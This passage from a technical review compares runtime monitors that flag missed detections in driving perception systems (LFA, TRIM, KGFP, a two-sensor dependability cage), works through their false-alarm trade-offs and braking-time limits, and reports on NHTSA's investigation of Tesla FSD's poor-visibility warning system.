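| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735 / 31% | 0.793 / 20% | 0.842 / 20% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798 / 42% | 0.774 / 33% | 0.805 / 13% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701 / 17% | 0.697 / 4% | 0.716 / 3% |

LFA has the highest AUROC in every row. Its lead over confidence is substantial on KITTI, but on BDD100K it is less than 0.01 with DETR and less than 0.02 with Faster R-CNN. The last-layer monitor does slightly worse than confidence on BDD100K. Because BDD100K is closer than KITTI to the variety of real driving, confidence looks much more useful here than in the LiDAR experiment. The two studies differ in sensor, detector and definition of a miss, but much of the contrast probably comes from using all the scores instead of only the highest.

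### How many false alarms?

Keser and Knoll stress LFA's low rate of unflagged errors on BDD100K but give no false alarm rates. Their AUROC figures allow a rough lower limit. If a monitor has detection rate t and false alarm rate f at its threshold, the two straight lines that join the corners of the ROC plot to that point enclose an area of (1 + t − f)/2. A curve of the usual shape lies on or above those lines, so

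f ≥ 1 + t − 2 × AUROC.

With Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, LFA has t = 0.969 and an AUROC of 0.716, so f is at least 54%. LFA flags nearly every frame with a miss partly because it flags more than half of the frames without one.

LFA's weakest result was with DETR on KITTI, where it failed to flag 21% of errors. Keser and Knoll's suggested explanation, that DETR was so accurate that few frames contained errors, is doubtful. The last-layer monitor's F1 score of 0.952 and detection rate of 94% imply that 96% of its alarms were real. At an AUROC of 0.891, that is possible only if most frames contained a miss. Either errors were common or the F1 scores follow a different definition.

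Yatbaz and colleagues report the trade-off between TRIM's detection rate and its false alarm rate. The table gives the false alarm rate at four detection rates, and the last two columns are calculated from the number of errors in the test set.

| Frames with a miss that TRIM flags | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real | Error rate among accepted frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% | 11% |
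| 80% | 50% | 22% | 7% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% | 5% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% | 4% |

At the 80% setting and two frames a second, TRIM would raise about one false alarm per second of trouble-free driving. At 99% detection, every version tested had a false alarm rate above 90%. The researchers conclude that TRIM should support other evidence and not trigger alarms by itself, which seems right.

### Comparing the detector with a general-purpose network

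A monitor can also bring in knowledge from outside the detector. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, pair the detector YOLOv8 with DINO, a network that learned general visual features from unlabelled images. Their monitor, KGFP, converts the features of each network into a list of 64 numbers. It learns to make the two lists point in the same direction when YOLOv8 finds every person in the image, and in different directions when it misses someone. The score is the cosine of the angle between the lists a and b:

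s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

If each list had two numbers instead of 64, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. This is above KGFP's threshold of 0.843, so the monitor would accept the image. The lists (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0 and trigger an alarm. Two random lists of 64 numbers almost always have a similarity near 0, so the monitor should raise an alarm if an unfamiliar image scrambles either network's features.

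Zimmermann and colleagues tested KGFP on everyday photographs of people from the COCO collection, not on driving scenes. YOLOv8 alone found 64.3% of the people. It found 84.5% of the people in the images that KGFP accepted with its threshold set for 5% false alarms. KGFP's AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.52 to 0.55 for three methods that measure only how unusual YOLOv8's features are.

Those three methods learned from images without misses, whereas KGFP also learned from labelled examples of failure. A classifier trained on the same labels but only DINO's features is a fairer comparison, and it reached 69.1%. Replacing the angle with an ordinary classifier on both sets of features gave 83.7%, so the angle contributed little. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test a classifier trained on YOLOv8's features alone, which would be the nearest equivalent of LFA.

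They did not test confidence as a signal either. They counted a person as found only if the box scored at least 0.5, so some of the missing 36% probably had boxes with lower scores. A monitor could count these discarded boxes with almost no extra computation, and it is unclear how much KGFP would add to that.

Crowds may also explain part of the improvement. Suppose 90 images show one person each, whom the detector finds, and ten show crowds of 20, of whom it finds half. It has found 190 of 290 people, or 66%. A monitor could raise this to 100%, with no false alarms, just by counting people and rejecting the ten crowded images. That would be a success by the chosen measure, but driving on a busy street requires detecting the particular pedestrian in the car's path. None of the three studies compares its monitor with a simple count of objects.

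KGFP's results on unusual images were much weaker. In photographs with rain, snow or fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1% without the monitor to 71.4% among the images it accepted. Across six kinds of unusual image, which also included cartoons, sketches and tattoos, the average rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% "on both ID data and novel visual domains", but its results contradict this for the novel domains. Although an alarm is supposed to be the default, the monitor must have accepted many images in which YOLOv8 missed most of the people.

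### What can a car do with an alarm?

The most direct remedy for a missed object is a second sensor. If the LiDAR detects a pedestrian whom the camera network has missed, the monitor has two lists of objects to compare. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, build on this idea and arrange a car's possible responses in steps:

- Drop the perception network that disagrees with the others and continue with the rest.
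- Switch to simple rules that group LiDAR points into clusters and fit rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians.
- Continue with restrictions, such as a lower top speed, or make a controlled stop.
- Pass the problem to a remote operator, who can change the driving mode, stop the car or drive it from a distance.

The comparison covers only a zone around the car, and the zone's size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. Without this limit, the camera and LiDAR results would constantly differ over distant objects that don't affect the drive. A second monitor checks the camera image for unfamiliar objects or behaviour and is meant to trigger the switch to the simple rules.

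Aslam and colleagues tested the two monitors separately with a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, a box with a picture of a car on it stood in the road. The camera network labelled it a truck and the LiDAR network gave it no label, so the car made an emergency stop. The system could not drop the faulty network because a disagreement between only two networks does not show which is wrong. In the other test, the second monitor flagged a person lying on the road, and the car stopped again. After the perception network was retrained on recordings of this scene, it recognised the person and the scene no longer triggered the alarm. The tests were demonstrations without detection or false alarm rates, and they did not include the switch to the simple rules.

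For a car with a driver, the alternative is to hand over control. Whether this works depends mainly on how soon the alarm comes.

### How much time is there?

The next table gives the distance a car travels from when an object becomes visible to when the car stops. The distances are based on firm braking at 7 metres per second squared and an illustrative three seconds for the driver to take over.

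| Response | Delay before braking | From 50 km/h | From 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking after one frame | 0.1 s | 15 m | 58 m |
| Automatic braking after a vote over one second | 1 s | 28 m | 83 m |
| Driver takes over and brakes | 3 s | 55 m | 138 m |

If a pedestrian becomes visible 40 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, either form of automatic braking is fast enough, but a handover to the driver would be too slow. A handover suits problems that the car can detect well in advance, such as thickening fog. Slowing down helps in both cases because it shortens the braking distance.

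Signals that need little extra computation fit these limits best. Confidence scores are already part of the model's output. TRIM's small network takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and computing the summaries it needs takes less than a millisecond on a high-end graphics processor. Keser and Knoll also report running times below a millisecond for LFA. Saliency maps that need dozens of passes, like ThirdEye's, are probably too slow to help when a pedestrian has just stepped into the road.

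KGFP has to run a second large network, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave its running time for future work. They suggest checking only some video frames. At ten frames a second, if KGFP checks every fifth frame, an alarm could come 0.4 seconds later than if it checked every frame. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 6 metres in that time.

A monitor could gain time by predicting misses before they happen. Yatbaz and colleagues trained a version of TRIM to predict whether CenterPoint would miss something 1.5 seconds later. Its AUROC was 0.687, almost the same as its 0.692 for the current frame. But a detector that misses an object now will often still miss it a second later. Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor may therefore be detecting misses that have already begun, so the result does not establish that it would give 1.5 seconds of warning.

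### Tesla's degradation detection system

Fog, dust and glare often last long enough for even a slow monitor to detect them. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added what the regulator calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to warn the driver when conditions such as fog or glare make the cameras' view too poor.

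The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2024 covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes with FSD engaged in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis and extended it to an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one, and planned to analyse six more incidents that might be related. The agency must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

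NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) sets out the agency's findings from the first stage. In the crashes it had reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also led the agency to further crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the monitor that should have reported poor visibility either missed the problem or warned the driver too late to react.

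Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In April 2025, Tesla announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the camera system's problems with glare. That would improve what the cameras can see rather than how the system warns drivers. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, and it was concerned that both the original and updated systems failed to warn drivers properly.

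NHTSA asked for much more detail in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July. Many of its questions would apply to any runtime monitor. It asked how the system recognises an obscured view and at what confidence value it alerts the driver. It also asked how long the system takes to detect an obstruction after it first appears, and how long after detection the alert is given and FSD switches itself off. For two components called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", it requested counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It also requested an account of any changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause.

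A monitor that detects fog in time can still fail if the driver doesn't notice its alert. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made the change and what evidence it had about the effect on safety. The reason is not public, but one possibility is that drivers found the alert annoying.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but on 6 August NHTSA gave the company more time for some of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation was still open at that point, and NHTSA was gathering evidence to decide whether to seek a recall.

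Public documents may never show which signals Tesla's monitor uses. The July request lists confidence scores and sensor status only as examples of what the answer might contain. It also covers the training data and classification thresholds of the two "Failsafe" components, so part of the system is probably a trained classifier, but its inputs are unknown. Tesla has claimed confidentiality for an entire earlier response, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) confirms that no public version exists. The case is therefore evidence of how hard it is for a car to monitor itself, but it does not test perturbation detectors, softmax confidence or saliency maps.

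The nine crashes also can't show how often the monitor fails. NHTSA learned of seven from mandatory crash reports or the media and of two from Tesla, so its list leaves out every drive on which a timely warning led the driver to take over. It may also leave out some crashes, because Tesla said gaps in its data kept it from identifying them all consistently. To estimate a detection rate, the agency would need to know how often FSD drove into poor visibility and how often it gave a warning in time.
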